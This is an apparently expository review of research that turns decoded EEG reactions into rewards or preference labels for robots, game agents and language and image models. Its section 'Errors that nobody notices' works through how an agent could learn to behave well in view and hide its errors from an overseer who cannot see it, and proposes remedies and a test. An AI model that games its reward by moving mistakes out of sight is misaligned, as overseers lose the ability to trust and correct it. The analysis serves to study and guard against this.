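Predictions depend on what a person knows. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, analysed data from 33 people who watched a man, who was in fact fictitious, guess which of two shells hid a ball. In half the trials, the ball changed shells during the shuffle. The observers could see this and believed that the player could not, so they expected him to choose the wrong shell. If he chose the right one, his choice was correct but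 unexpected.

An early dip, at about 160 ms, was larger the less the observers expected the player's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence is modest, since expectation explained only about 2 percent of the relevant variance, and the researchers had predicted the effect in a later part of the response, where it did not appear. But *Slip or fallacy?*, a study of pianists, mentions recent supporting findings from the same laboratory that expectation alone could explain why observed errors and correct actions produce different responses.

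The switched ball is a cue hidden from anyone who sees only the player's choices. If they also had a record of the observers' brain responses, they would see that a correct answer had provoked a reaction but could not work out why.

### A visible fault and an unseen shout

Suppose the arm has a 4 percent chance of making a visible fault in any two-second stretch, there is a 1 percent chance that someone shouts outside the camera's view, and there is a 95 percent chance that neither happens. The supervisor's brain responds the same way to a fault and to a shout, so the decoder raises an alarm 70 percent of the time in both cases. When neither happens, it raises a false alarm 13.2 percent of the time, the rate from the robot-arm experiment.

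Before the alarm, the odds of a fault over a shout are 4 to 1. After it, they are

4 × 0.70 / 0.70 = 4.

The alarm has made both explanations more likely, but it has not favoured either. The table gives the probabilities for this case and two others. In one, a second supervisor also reacts, and the two decoders make their mistakes independently. In the other, someone checks the camera images and the robot's log and finds no fault. The check finds 90 percent of visible faults and never reports one that is not there.

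| What happened | Before any alarm | After one alarm | After alarms from two supervisors | After one alarm and a check that finds no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 78.2% | 40.3% | 92.8% |
| Visible fault | 4% | 17.5% | 47.7% | 2.1% |
| Unseen shout | 1% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 5.2% |

A second alarm makes it much more likely that something happened, but a fault is still four times as likely as a shout. That ratio would stay the same even with a hundred supervisors, but the check changes it without using any brain signal.

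The result assumes that both causes have the same chance of triggering an alarm, which is a simplification. Surprising sounds produced a larger P3 than surprising sights, so the decoder might catch 80 percent of reactions to a shout and 70 percent of reactions to a fault. An alarm would then lower the odds of a fault rather than a shout from 4 to 3.5, and the probability from 80 to 78 percent. A decoder trained to distinguish sounds from sights with 65 percent accuracy would separate the two causes better. If it reported a sound, the probability of a fault would fall to 68 percent. A fault would still be more likely than a shout, and the sound might have been harmless.

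### What the date of a reaction adds

The time of an alarm is more useful than its size because it shows where to look in other records. Suppose a microphone in the room picks up three unrelated loud sounds a minute, at random moments, and detects 90 percent of shouts. If the button press is the only record of the reaction, the cause could lie anywhere in the previous five seconds or so. The chance that an unrelated sound occurs in that period is 1 − e^(−5/20), or 22 percent. Finding a sound there multiplies the odds of a shout by 0.90 / 0.22, or about 4, which raises the probability of a shout from 20 to 50 percent.

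If the EEG narrows the search to one second, an unrelated sound has only a 5 percent chance of falling in it. A sound in that second therefore favours the shout as the cause by a factor of about 18, which raises its probability to 82 percent. The brain signal still does not identify the cause, but it makes a coincidence less likely. The calculation assumes that a visible fault would not itself produce a noise, but a dropped part would, and a colleague might shout because of the fault.

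If the search finds nothing, as in the last column of the table, a hidden cue is then more likely than a visible fault, but by far the most likely explanation is that the supervisor did not react at all. An unexplained alarm is therefore weak evidence of a hidden cue as long as false alarms are common. At about 250 false alarms an hour, the count would vary by about 16 from hour to hour by chance alone. If hidden cues made the supervisor react ten times an hour, the decoder would add only seven alarms, too few to notice against that variation.

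The button press makes it very likely that she reacted to something. Leaving out the row for "nothing", the last column gives a 29 percent chance of a fault that the check missed and a 71 percent chance of a shout. The shout stands for anything the robot's sensors do not record, including a memory or a mistaken belief. When a press has no visible trigger, it is therefore worth asking the supervisor what made her stop the arm, and the time of her reaction helps to make the question specific. She might remember what she heard just before 14.2 seconds, even if she does not remember why she pressed stop then.

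## Training robots and game agents on decoded reactions

A robot that learns by trial and error needs grades for thousands of movements. Several groups have taken those grades from decoded error-related potentials. These signals often don't show why a person reacted, and many individual readings are wrong. What the robot learns therefore depends on how the program turns readings into rewards and whether the wrong readings cancel out.

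### From a probability to a reward

The simplest way to turn the decoder's error probability p into a reward is to give −1 if p is above 0.5 and +1 otherwise. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used 1 − p instead. A few months later, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, subtracted p from 0.5, multiplied the result by a weight α, and added it to the reward for the task itself:

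total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p).

If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the brain signal contributes 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.09. When the movement neither finishes the task nor causes a collision, the task reward is zero, so the total is −0.09. The table compares the three rules.

| Reward from the brain signal | p = 0.2 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 − p | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
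| α(0.5 − p), with α = 0.3 | +0.09 | −0.015 | −0.09 |

The first rule penalizes a doubtful epoch as heavily as a clear one. The other two preserve the decoder's confidence, but 1 − p is never negative, so even a near-certain error produces a small positive reward.

Before weighting, 1 − p equals 0.5 − p plus half a point per step. If every attempt lasts equally long, the extra half point adds the same total to every behaviour, so it changes nothing. But if the agent can make an attempt last longer, it gains by doing so, since the half point adds 500 points over 1,000 extra steps.

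### Correcting a movement and learning a rule

A robot can use a reaction without learning anything from it. In 2017, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had people watch Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, sort objects to the left or the right. The participants knew the correct side, and when the decoder detected an error response, the robot switched sides. The decoder often misread the first response, but people also reacted when the robot then did the wrong thing, and using this second response improved accuracy. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, from the same year, points out that switching works only with two options, because with three, a detected error still leaves two possible answers.

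The robot arm in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* instead had to learn a rule, namely which of three movements a person wanted when they made a particular hand gesture. An infrared sensor measured the direction of the palm and how far the hand was closed. For each movement, the program calculated

score = predicted reward + κ × uncertainty

and chose the movement with the highest score. The uncertainty term, weighted by κ, makes the program try movements it knows little about. The brain response was the only source of reward. The decoder read two overlapping windows of 0.7 seconds around the start of each movement, and the movement earned 1 if neither contained an error response and 0 otherwise.

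Seven people used a simulated arm and seven used a real one. Balanced accuracy averaged 91 percent with the simulated arm and 90 percent with the real arm. With the real arm, it ranged from 73 to 98 percent. The simulated arm chose the right movement in 89 percent of 90 trials, and the real arm did so in 92 percent of 60.

Before each of those tests, the researchers gave the program a head start by training it on another person's gestures, three times each, with perfect feedback. They tested an untrained program with only one person, and its learning was stable. The range for the real arm is also uncertain because the arm made only four to seven errors per person, so a single missed error could lower a person's true positive rate by 14 to 25 percentage points.

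### Misses, false alarms and misrecorded gestures

In the gesture experiments, missed errors did more harm than false alarms. A missed error gives a wrong movement the full reward of 1, while a false alarm only withholds the reward from a correct one.

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020) examined this more closely in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, with eight people and a reward of 1 or −0.25. The participants added a fourth gesture partway through. The robot chose wrongly in 12.6 percent of trials when it had a head start and in 31.8 percent when it started from nothing.

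Among the robots that started from scratch, the share of errors the decoder missed correlated with the number of wrong movements (0.71). The raw number of missed errors had a higher correlation (0.93), but it overstates the effect because a robot that errs often gives the decoder more errors to miss. Among robots with a head start, the correlation for the share of errors missed was only 0.21 and not significant, while the false alarm rate correlated more strongly with wrong movements (0.58).

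The reward values may explain why missed errors hurt learning when the robot had no head start. In those sessions, the decoder missed 37 percent of errors and raised false alarms in 14 percent of correct trials. At those rates, a wrong movement earned 0.37 × 1 − 0.63 × 0.25, or about +0.22 on average, and a correct one earned +0.83. Until the robot tries the correct movement, the predicted reward for that movement is zero, so the robot may repeat a wrong movement that has already earned a positive reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, a wrong movement would have averaged −0.25.

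The study also found that a correctly decoded reaction can train the robot incorrectly. The sensor misrecorded nearly 6 percent of gestures. Suppose a person gestures left, but the sensor records "right" and the robot moves right. The person sees an error, the decoder correctly reports it, and the robot receives a penalty, even though it should move right when the sensor records "right". The robot would have learned this correctly only if the decoder had missed the person's reaction.

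In one session of 120 trials, the robot correctly followed a misrecorded gesture eight times, and the decoder penalised it six of those times. A better decoder would have penalised it all eight times, because the person's real gesture was a hidden cue, like the shout in the stop-button case.

### Collecting the reactions first

The gesture robots made one movement per trial and waited for the reaction. An agent that needs thousands of steps would exhaust its overseer this way. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured this burden with five people who watched a program move through a maze, one step every 1.5 seconds.

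In the first method, the program used a reaction to every step it took while learning, and subtracted a penalty whenever the decoder reported an error. This required about 2,070 reactions per person, or 52 minutes of uninterrupted watching. In the second method, people watched 20 attempts at the maze before training began, which required about 506 reactions, or 13 minutes. The program then learned 2.25 times as fast as one without brain signals.

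To use so few reactions, Xu and colleagues fitted a model of the person's judgement:

P(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

Q(s, a) is how good the person seems to think action *a* is in state *s*, V(s) makes the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, and τ controls how sharply the person prefers the better ones. The fit raises P for actions that passed without a detected reaction and lowers it for actions that drew one. Because the probabilities must fit all the reactions together, one misread reaction has limited influence. In tests on two people, whose decoders were 71 and 78 percent accurate, the method worked better than fitting a network directly to the labels.

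The program then turned the model into an extra reward, weighted by 3e^(−n/80) after *n* attempts. The weight started at 3 and fell to 1.1 after 80 attempts and 0.02 after 400, so by the end the program was learning almost entirely from the reward for finishing the maze.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could work on a game it had not seen, since nobody can label the errors in a game that is still unsolved. They scored decoders on how well they ranked errors above correct moves, where 0.5 is guessing. Decoders trained and tested on a maze game scored 0.89. Decoders trained on a game of catching a falling egg scored 0.81 on the maze, and those trained on a cursor that moved along a line scored 0.69. An easy game can therefore supply the training data for a harder one, but how well the decoder works depends on which game is used.

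*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* gives two further reasons for collecting the reactions first. No one has to wear electrodes while its driving program learns, and the reward can be computed before an error happens because a network predicts the response from the image of the road.

### Reactions as a guide to exploration

Decoded reactions can also influence an agent without entering its reward. In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019), Akinola and colleagues first trained a decoder. Then a person watched the agent, and a network learned from the decoded reactions to predict which actions the person would accept. Finally, the agent learned to reach its goal from a sparse reward, given only for success. At the start of this stage, the network's predictions guided where the agent went, and it gradually relied on them less.

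The suggestions help because an agent learns nothing from a sparse reward until it has succeeded at least once, which may take a very long time by chance. Akinola and colleagues chose a learning method by simulating an overseer whose feedback was wrong at a fixed rate. They then tested the method with real EEG on several navigation tasks, where it outperformed learning from the sparse reward and from a richer one that accounted for the distance to the goal.

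Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, used the same three stages to test whether brain signals work as well as asking people directly. In their simulation, a robot arm carried a block around a wall to a target. Three people judged its moves silently while wearing dry electrodes, and three pressed a key for "correct" or "incorrect". Each person supplied 1,000 judgements. The researchers also repeated the keyboard training with 30 percent of the answers reversed, to imitate a poor decoder.

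The final score counts successes, with less credit for those that involve detours. Each figure is an average over ten training runs. The decoder score is again the chance that the decoder ranks an error above a correct move.

| Source of the suggestions | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| EEG, decoder score 0.77 | 0.59 |
| EEG, decoder score 0.65 | 0.33 |
| EEG, decoder score 0.53 | 0.60 |
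| Keyboard (three people) | 0.62 to 0.65 |
| Keyboard with 30 percent of answers reversed | 0.48 to 0.69 |

Two of the three people with electrodes helped the robot nearly as much as the people with keyboards. Oddly, the decoder closest to guessing, with a score of 0.53, did as well as the best one. Vukelić and colleagues regard this as a sign that the method tolerates poor decoders. The decoder may also have been better than its score suggests, since the score came from about 60 test trials and has a standard error of about 0.08.

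Almost any set of suggestions might help the robot. A network that keeps sending the arm in one direction might find the target sooner than random moves do, whatever the network was trained on. Training a robot on random judgements would have shown how much of the gain came from people's reactions.

The people may also have contributed less knowledge than it seems. A planning program calculated the shortest path, and an arrow on the screen showed them the next move. They only had to notice whether the arm followed the arrow.

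How well key presses compare with EEG readings also depends on how fast the agent moves. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to label the moves of a maze agent by hand. The workers who kept up caught 53 percent of the wrong moves when the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, but only 22 percent when it moved every half second. Xu and colleagues conclude that EEG is more accurate, but they compared unsupervised online workers with volunteers in a laboratory, and some of the difference may be due to effort.

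### Stored reactions to another robot

The last two reward formulas come from two 2025 studies by a different group from the one that ran the gesture experiments. These studies used a harder task, in which a simulated arm with seven joints had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. In July 2025, Kim, Shin and Lee compared three rewards. The sparse one rewarded success and penalised collisions. The dense one, which the researchers designed by hand, also rewarded staying close to an ideal path. The third added the decoded brain signal to the sparse reward.

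| Reward | Success early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Sparse plus brain signal | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.39 (± 0.39) |
| Dense | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 (± 0.45) |

In November, Kim, Shin and Jang trained the arm for longer and varied the weight α.

| α | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 0.22 (± 0.38) | 2.54 (± 9.49) |
| 0.1 | 0.33 (± 0.43) | 2.98 (± 9.91) |
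| 0.2 | 0.30 (± 0.43) | 3.74 (± 15.79) |
| 0.3 | 0.37 (± 0.45) | 2.41 (± 9.03) |
| 0.4 | 0.26 (± 0.42) | 3.40 (± 15.72) |
| 0.5 | 0.14 (± 0.32) | 1.86 (± 15.17) |

The spreads are very wide. If they are standard deviations, they are close to the largest that such averages allow. A success rate that is always either 0 or 1 and averages 0.37 has a standard deviation of 0.48, close to the reported 0.45. In each run, the arm therefore seems to have either mastered the task or failed almost completely, and the averages mostly reflect how often it mastered it. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random starting points, and an average of five such results has a standard error of about 0.2, more than the gap between 0.37 and 0.22. The figures are also too noisy to support the paper's conclusion that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, since the average number of collisions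 rose at α = 0.1 and 0.2.

The studies found different best weights. In the July study, 0.7 worked better than 0.1 or 0.4, while in the November study, anything above 0.3 reduced the arm's final performance. The studies used different formulas and training times, so neither value will necessarily suit another task.

A more basic problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm as it learned. Both studies used recordings, published by Ehrlich and Cheng in 2019, of 12 people watching a real robot that sometimes did something unexpected. Each person's decoder learned from the other 11 people's recordings. During training, the program fed stored segments of the recordings to the decoder and used the output to grade the simulated arm.

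An epoch that followed an error would be informative only if it were paired with a movement that was an error. Neither paper gives a rule for pairing them, nor does *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Suzie Kim's master's thesis on the July experiment. The July paper describes "time-aligned epochs" from a buffer that imitated a live recording, and the November paper describes epochs "streamed sequentially". The July paper reports that most decoders were 70 to 90 percent accurate during training, but the stored epochs came with labels, so the researchers could have calculated this accuracy without knowing what the arm was doing.

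The program could have paired epochs with the arm's movements in two ways. If it took the epochs in their stored order, the grades were unrelated to the movements, and the arm could not have learned from them which movements were good. Any real improvement would then need another explanation, such as a steady bonus or added randomness changing how the arm explored. If the program instead picked an error epoch whenever the arm made a mistake, the simulation already had a rule for detecting mistakes, and the brain recordings only made that rule less accurate.

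In either case, the results show at most that an arm can learn from grades as unreliable as a decoder's, not that a person could teach the arm by watching it. Repeating the training with the epochs in random order would help distinguish the two cases, because shuffling would remove the benefit only if the matching had produced it.

At α = 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a strong brain signal made it overcautious. Another possible explanation is that p was usually below 0.5, in which case the formula gave the arm a small bonus at most steps whatever it did, and an arm that hardly moved could collect that bonus without risking a collision. McDuff and Kapoor's simulated car similarly stayed safe by barely moving when the pulse-based reward had most of the weight.

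### When misreadings cancel out

Unreliable grades can still teach the right behaviour. Suppose the program gives −1 for an alarm and +1 for no alarm. A movement that triggers an alarm with probability *d* then earns

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

on average. At the rates from the robot-arm experiment by Lopes-Dias and colleagues (70 percent for errors and 13.2 percent for correct trials), wrong movements earn −0.40 and correct ones +0.74. The correct movement wins in the long run, even if errors are so rare that most alarms are false, because false alarms lower the reward of all correct movements by the same amount.

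A less accurate decoder narrows the gap between the two averages, so the program must try each movement more times to detect it. The table assumes equal true positive and true negative rates. The last column gives the number of tries per movement needed for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

| Balanced accuracy | Correct movement earns | Wrong movement earns | Tries of each movement |
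|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | −0.8 | 2 |
| 80% | +0.6 | −0.6 | 4 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −0.4 | 11 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.2 | 48 |
| 55% | +0.1 | −0.1 | 198 |

Noise of this sort only slows learning, although the slowdown becomes severe as the error rate nears 50 percent. A robot rarely makes the same movement twice, but a network that treats similar movements alike can average out the noise across them.

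The averaging requires new readings. The arm in the 2025 studies learned with a method that stores past movements with their rewards and reuses them many times. Reusing a movement adds no new evidence about it, so if the decoder misread the reaction, every reuse repeats the mistake.

The averaging also requires misreadings to be equally likely for all correct movements, and equally likely for all wrong ones. Suppose the supervisor flinches at fast movements, so a fast, correct movement triggers an alarm 60 percent of the time. Suppose she is also slow to notice when the arm drifts off its path, so a drift triggers an alarm only 20 percent of the time. The fast movement then gets an average reward of −0.2 and the drift gets +0.6. More data will make these averages more precise, but the program will still rank the drift above the correct movement.

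If a hidden cue, such as a shout, occurs at random moments, it lowers the reward for all of the robot arm's movements equally and only slows learning. But if the shouts coincide with the blue crate, the arm learns to avoid whatever it tends to do near the crate.

A systematic misreading also does more damage the longer the brain signal influences the agent. Xu and colleagues reduced the signal's weight over time, and Akinola and colleagues used it only to suggest where to explore. In both designs, the task reward can eventually correct what the agent learned from a misreading, provided the agent still tries alternatives. But this works only if the task reward already describes what the overseer wants, in which case the brain signal only speeds up learning. If the aim is to teach the arm something the task reward leaves out, such as how close to a person it may come, the signal has to keep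 its weight, and its systematic errors will continue to affect what the arm learns.

### Errors that nobody notices

The supervisor may not react because the arm did well or because she missed its mistake. All the reward formulas treat these cases alike, so in principle a robot could get more reward by making its errors harder to notice. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

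Suppose α is 0.3 and the decoder outputs 0.8 when it detects a reaction and 0.2 when it does not, so the brain signal adds −0.09 or +0.09 to the reward. The arm can carry a part carefully around the crate or take a shortcut that scrapes it. The shortcut saves time, which adds 0.05 to the task reward. When the supervisor cannot see the scrape, the decoder detects a reaction only as often as it does for correct movements.

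| Movement | Chance of an alarm | Average from the brain signal | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 13.2% | +0.066 | +0.066 |
| Shortcut in view | 70% | −0.036 | +0.014 |
| Shortcut out of view | 13.2% | +0.066 | +0.116 |

An arm that learns from these totals will be careful while the supervisor can see it and scrape the crate when she cannot. It can find the higher reward by trial and error, without any intention to deceive her. Raising α would not help, because the brain signal is the same for both routes when she cannot see the arm.

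For this to happen, the arm must be able to tell the two situations apart, for instance from a camera image showing where she is standing. It must also be able to choose between more and less noticeable errors. The gesture robots had little opportunity to do this because they had only three or four movements, all in plain view. The 2025 studies could not have revealed the effect either, because the people in the recordings were not watching the arm and so could not lose sight of it.

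Some evidence suggests that decoders detect some errors more easily than others. In the maze experiment by Xu and colleagues, accuracy averaged 77 percent when the agent moved to the wrong square and 72 percent when it wrongly stayed where it was. Nine of the ten errors that the decoder recognised best were wrong moves. Xu and colleagues suggest that some errors matter more to people. The difference is small, but it would slightly favour an agent that fails by doing nothing. Gradual errors, and errors that happen while the overseer is busy or bored, may also produce weaker responses.

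One remedy is to set the brain signal to zero instead of +0.09 whenever an eye tracker shows that the supervisor is looking elsewhere. The shortcut out of view would then earn 0.05, less than the careful route in view, so the arm would no longer gain by moving its work out of sight. But if a part has to go somewhere she cannot see, the careful route there would earn nothing and the shortcut would still earn 0.05. To remove that advantage, someone would have to inspect the crate or add a penalty for scrapes to the task reward.

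Replacing the live overseer with a network that predicts her reactions would not solve the problem. The network's attention can't lapse, but it is trained on the reactions of people who sometimes looked away. If they consistently missed some type of error, the network will predict no reaction to it, and an agent could exploit that gap until the network is updated.

Researchers could test for the effect directly by training an arm on live reactions with a screen hiding part of the table, and recording every scrape with a camera that has no part in its training. If the arm learned to exploit the screen, scrapes would become rarer in view and more common behind it. A second arm, trained with the same screen but with rewards based on the camera, would show whether the hidden area was just harder to work in.

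## Reading preferences from EEG for language and image models

An overseer watching a robot can react to a definite event, such as a swerve, but a person reading two chatbot answers may have no such event to react to. Suppose answer A is clear but contains a wrong date, while answer B is accurate but rambling. The reader notices the date, gradually loses patience with B, and still prefers A. A decoder that detected only the reaction to the date would count it against A and miss the impatience with B, which has no clear start.

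Developers train language models partly on preferences, which are verdicts that compare whole answers. To infer preferences from EEG, a decoder has to combine the activity recorded over dozens or hundreds of words into one score per answer. Reactions to single words could still help by showing what to change in an answer.

### Tying a reaction to a word

Researchers can show words one at a time and record when each one appears. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* with 27 people and 120 one-sentence picture descriptions written by an AI model. Half of the sentences contained a hallucination, a fluent but false statement. Participants looked at a picture for six seconds, read its description at one word every 750 ms, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched.

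When people spotted a hallucination, a decoder could tell the false word from ordinary words. It scored 0.94 when trained on the same person and 0.86 when trained on other people, while guessing would score 0.5. For hallucinations people missed, the scores were close to 0.5. The researchers conclude that the signal depends on the reader recognising the error.

That conclusion is plausible, but another of their results complicates it. If the brain responds to missed hallucinations as it does to ordinary words, a decoder should separate noticed hallucinations from missed ones about as well as it separates noticed ones from ordinary words. Instead, it scored near chance on noticed versus missed hallucinations, between 0.46 and 0.55. The likely reason is a shortage of examples. People recognised 86 to 91 percent of hallucinations, depending on the type, which left only about seven missed ones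 per person.

The decoder may also have picked up properties of the words. Brain responses to noticed hallucinations and to ordinary words already differed 50 to 120 ms after the word appeared. The researchers attribute this to attention, but that is early for a reader to have understood a word, so differences in length or appearance could have contributed. A reader who spots a false word also knows which key to press, so some of the later activity could be preparation for pressing it.

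The key press shows that the reader rejected the sentence, and the EEG shows which word prompted the rejection. But reading this way is slow, since a 300-word answer takes almost four minutes at 750 ms a word.

### Movie reviews as preferences

An eye tracker lets people read at their own pace during an EEG recording. Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018), in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*, recorded 12 native English speakers as they read 400 sentences from movie reviews, one at a time. The eye tracker showed when each reader was looking at each word, so the researchers could extract the EEG for that word.

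*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used these recordings to train a language model. The readers had never compared two texts, so Harada and Oseki built the comparisons afterwards. Other people had already labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and counted the positive one as preferred.

Their decoder, based on the language model Llama 3, received the text along with 840 EEG features for each word, and gave every sentence a score s. The probability that sentence A is preferred to sentence B is

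P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 percent. Training adjusts the decoder to make this probability high when A is the positive sentence. The table shows how often two versions of the decoder ordered new pairs correctly. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Input | Llama 3 | Llama 3, tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
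| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the accuracy came from the text. EEG added 3.6 percentage points in the first version and 2.5 in the second, and both gains were statistically significant. The 3.6-point gain is about 130 of the 3,640 test pairs. But each positive sentence appeared in 26 pairs, so better scores for about six sentences could account for the whole gain. Harada and Oseki did not test a decoder that used EEG alone.

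The decoder's choices then served as training data for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of texts, one marked as preferred, so that the model becomes more likely to produce the preferred text and less likely to produce the other than a frozen copy of the model is. It doesn't require training a separate program to predict rewards.

DPO used only the order of the two scores, so a doubtful choice counted as much as a confident one. The word-by-word timing was also lost, because neither the sentence score nor the final label shows which word a reader reacted to.

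Harada and Oseki trained GPT-2-large, a small, older language model, to write positive movie reviews. To compare EEG with explicit labels, they used the 47 sentences that the readers had also rated from 1 to 5 with a key press, which gave 506 pairs. Another AI model judged which of two generated reviews was more positive. The model trained on EEG-based choices did about as well as, or slightly better than, the one trained on key presses, and both beat the untrained model.

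However, a third model, trained on choices made from the text alone, did about as well. The experiment shows that the decoder's labels were good enough for this task, but not that the EEG helped the final model. The task was also easy. The untrained model already wrote positive text more than 70 percent of the time when given the prompt "movie review:", so training only had to push it further in that direction. After training on all the pairs, the model followed even hostile openings with praise. For example, it answered "Absolutely!" to an opening that asked whether anyone needed a 77-minute film on its subject.

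### Whose opinion the decoder learned

The labels in this experiment describe the sentences, not the readers' opinions of them. When the readers rated the 47 sentences, their answers matched the existing labels 79.53 percent of the time. A recording of a reader's brain could be most useful in the other fifth of cases, where the reader disagreed with the label. But even in those cases, the decoder was trained to predict the existing label rather than the reader's own opinion.

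The comparison with random numbers is still worthwhile, because similar research has failed it. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) found that programs meant to turn EEG into text did about as well on noise as on EEG. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the test with eight models on the same collection of recordings that Harada and Oseki used. The usual scoring method gives the program the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. Under that method, one model scored 43.3 for word overlap with real EEG and 43.6 with noise. The language models were completing sentences using patterns they had learned from text.

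Harada and Oseki's decoder did better with EEG than with noise, so the recordings contained useful information. That information could have reflected the reader's feelings about the sentence, but it could also have reflected word length or how long the eyes rested on each word. One test would be to replace each recording with another person's recording of the same sentence. If accuracy stayed the same, the decoder would be using responses to the sentence that readers share.

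Preparation for a key press is a smaller concern here because, after most sentences, readers all pressed the same key to continue, whatever they thought of the review. But this also weakens the argument that EEG saves effort, since they could have pressed one of five rating keys instead.

### Judging pairs of answers

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) comes closer to the way developers collect preferences. Twenty-one people compared pairs of AI models' answers to questions about pictures while researchers recorded their EEG. The recordings contained some information about which answer was better, and they matched human preferences more closely than they matched an AI model's labels. This is mildly encouraging because a decoder that only picked up obvious features of the answers might match both kinds of label equally well, although people and AI models may also care about different features.

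The researchers then combined the EEG with existing reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people will prefer. The combination did no better than the reward models alone, but it did better with real EEG than with noise in its place.

A weak signal can carry real information and still change almost no decisions. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 75 percent chance of being preferred, or odds of 3 to 1, and an EEG decoder that is right 55 percent of the time favours B. If their mistakes are independent, the odds for A become

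3 × 0.45 / 0.55 = 2.5.

A is still the better guess. The EEG could change the choice only when the reward model gave A a probability between 45 and 55 percent, and few pairs may fall in that range.

Beating noise is also an easier test than beating the reward model alone, because adding noise can make results worse, as the random numbers did in Harada and Oseki's experiment. An EEG signal that had no effect would have passed a comparison with noise.

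The participants in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* were already judging the answers, so a button press would have given their preference directly. To be useful, EEG would need to add something that a single preference label for each pair leaves out, such as how strongly they preferred one answer or which sentence decided their choice.

### Satisfaction as a signal to try again

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, decoded only whether a person was satisfied with a picture, rather than which of two answers they preferred. Ten people each saw 130 pictures made by AI from written prompts. For each picture, they read the prompt for five seconds, saw it with the picture for three, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They then judged the picture again, and the researchers dropped trials in which the two judgments differed.

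The best decoder, a large network pretrained on other EEG recordings, was right 80.68 percent of the time when the two verdicts were equally common. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use, because dropping inconsistent trials removed many of the pictures people were unsure about.

In the second part of the study, if the decoder classified a person's reaction to a picture as dissatisfaction, an AI model that can read images compared the picture with the prompt and rewrote the prompt to fix any defects. The image generator then made a new picture. This could happen up to five times. The share of pictures that satisfied people rose with all seven image generators, for example from 65 to 92 percent with GPT-4o's and from 3 to 28 percent with Stable Diffusion XL.

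These figures compare the final picture with the first one, so they combine the effect of the EEG with the effect of rewriting the prompt. The EEG only determined whether to try again. When a picture was supposed to show seven ice cubes and three coins but showed the wrong numbers, the AI model had to find the mistake itself.

To see why this matters, suppose 40 percent of first pictures satisfy people, and the decoder is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the person is satisfied. The table gives the final share of satisfying pictures if the program always rewrites five times, if it stops based on the EEG, and if it stops based on a button press.

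| Chance that a rewritten picture satisfies | Always rewrite | EEG decides | Button decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, no better than the first | 40% | 71% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 85% | almost 100% |

In the top row, all of the gain comes from stopping at the right time. In the bottom row, satisfaction rises from 40 to 85 percent with EEG, but 40 of those 45 points would have come from rewriting alone. Zhang, Shen and colleagues did not run the loop without EEG, so it is unclear which row is closer to their results. Their results improved steadily over five rounds, which they argue shows that the EEG was guiding the process, but an AI model that corrects a few defects each round would produce the same pattern.

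In both rows, a button works better than the decoder, which only predicts what the person would press. The researchers intend the system for people who cannot press buttons or speak, such as some people with motor neurone disease. But all ten participants were healthy, and the method depends on a button press, because the decoder was trained on EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before it. For someone who cannot press a button, the program would have to choose the time window another way, perhaps by counting from when the picture appears.

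### Verdict, picture or finger

Leaving out the last 0.3 seconds removes the button press but not the preparation for it, which can begin more than a second earlier. If "satisfied" and "unsatisfied" have different buttons, a decoder could learn which one the person is about to press. Zhang, Shen and colleagues give two arguments against this. Accuracy was highest between 2 and 1 seconds before the press and fell closer to it, whereas preparation should become easier to detect as the press approaches. Also, removing the electrodes over the brain's main movement areas reduced accuracy less than removing any other group. Removing the frontal electrodes reduced it most, to 75.88 percent.

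Both results make a simple movement signal unlikely. They are weaker evidence against an early plan to press a particular button, because frontal areas also help plan movements. Swapping the buttons halfway through the session would test this more directly, because a decoder that had learned the button rather than the verdict would start predicting the opposite verdict.

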